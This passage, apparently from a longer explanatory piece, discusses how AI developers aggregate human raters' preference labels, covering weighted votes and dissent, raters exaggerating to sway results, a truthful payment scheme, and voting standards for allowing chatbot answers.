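Chhan and colleagues simulated hundreds of crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points. They then trained simulated robots to walk or run using labels from two of the crowds. Training on weighted votes instead of majority votes improved the robots' performance for the crowd where the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate, but made little difference for the other crowd.

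The weighting can also treat dissent as error. A rater who sincerely disagrees with the majority on half of the pairs gets a weight near zero, as someone who guesses would. A rater who disagrees on most pairs gets a negative weight, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite choice. If the raters who objected to the "lynching tree" conversation had been a small minority who often disagreed with the others, their objections could have counted in its favour.

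Chhan and colleagues use this sensitivity to dissent to find minority views. In one test, 110 simulated raters preferred a hopping robot to move forwards and 40 preferred it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the weights clearly separated the two groups, and the software could estimate each group's labels with an error of about 1% or less. Later, the robot did both well at once, so the groups preferred the same clips and the weights no longer separated them. A search for different views about safety would likewise need clips on which raters disagree.

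To distinguish dissenters from careless raters, a developer could ask some questions twice. A person with a settled view usually gives the same answer again, while someone guessing between two options repeats their answer only half the time. Chhan and colleagues' method requires every rater to label every pair, and they tested it only on simulated people.

### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who knows how the developer combines opinions may misreport their own to change the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raters divide 100% of their support between two answers. One rater gives the first answer 60% and the second 40%, and all the others give 20% and 80%. The developer takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to 100%.

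If everyone is honest, the lowest support figures for the two answers are 20% and 40%, which gives the first answer 33%. But if the lone rater reports 87% support for the first answer and 13% for the second, the first answer gets 60%, which is what that rater wanted. This lie works against any number of honest raters. With a simple average over 100 people, it would move the first answer's support by less than one percentage point. Rules that protect whoever is least satisfied are therefore especially easy to manipulate.

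To discourage this, Park and colleagues adapt a payment scheme from auction theory. The developer picks the result $\hat p$ with the smallest total distance $d$ from the reported opinions $P_j$. Each rater $i$ then pays for the harm that their report does to the others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, \hat p) - \min_p \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p).$$

The first sum is how far the other raters are from the actual result, and the second is how far they would be from their best result without rater $i$. Park and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is then each rater's best strategy, whatever the others report.

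Suppose three raters' support for the first answer is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and distance is the squared difference, so the result is the average of their reports. If the third rater is honest, the result is 0.33. Their distance from it is 0.071 and their charge is 0.036, for a total loss of 0.107. If they report 1 instead, the result moves to 0.47 and their distance falls to 0.018, but their charge rises to 0.142 and their total loss to 0.160.

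The scheme assumes that raters act alone. If two raters support the answer by 0.2 and two by 0.6, each of the second pair loses 0.053 when both report honestly, but only 0.040 when both exaggerate their support to 0.8. The scheme also requires a way to charge people for their opinions. Park and colleagues suggest taxes by a regulator or lower payments from the developer, but their experiments, on text summaries, did not test how people respond to such charges. Raters who report honestly can also be wrong about what is dangerous.

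### Unanimity, majority or the worst-off

The table compares four standards for deciding whether a chatbot may give an answer, assuming people vote according to their true interests. Gains and losses are relative to a refusal, except in the last row.

| Effect of the answer | Forbid if everyone objects | Forbid if a majority objects | Highest average | Best for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
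| 98% lose 5, 2% gain 5 | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| 80% gain 0.1, 20% lose 5 | Allow | Allow | Forbid | Forbid |
| 98% gain 4, 2% lose 5 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| 60% lose 5 from the answer, 40% lose 6 from a refusal | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow 55% of the time |

Requiring unanimity has a strong claim to legitimacy, because nobody has to obey a safety rule they reject. But it lets a single person block a rule that protects everyone else. A developer could instead allow only answers that nobody objects to, but that would forbid all four answers in the table, including useful medical information that offends 2% of readers.

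Requiring near-unanimity instead of full unanimity reduces the effect of careless mistakes. If each of 100 raters independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a rule, at least 90 will accept it more than 99.99% of the time. It would not help where groups disagree, as in the lynching conversation, which only a modest majority called unsafe. A majority vote would forbid that reply, while a 90% threshold would allow it.

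A majority vote is easy to explain and needs little data, and one dishonest person can hardly change the result. These are advantages when most people recognise the danger, but they count for less when it falls mainly on a minority, because the vote doesn't record how much the minority stands to lose. The average takes those losses into account, though enough small benefits can outweigh them.

The worst-off standard is most persuasive when the loss is serious, such as physical injury. Its weakness is that a group of any size can block something valuable to everyone else. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules between it and the average:

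$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is what person $i$ gains and $N$ is the number of people. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula gives the average, and very negative values give the lowest individual score. For the answer in the third row of the table, the score is 3.8 at zero, 2.0 at −0.5 and −1.1 at −1. The developer would therefore allow the answer at −0.5 and forbid it at −1. The harmful answer in the second row scores below zero at all three settings.

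The labels do not determine the right value of $\alpha$. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. They also warn against treating a trained policy as a statement of what the population collectively wants.
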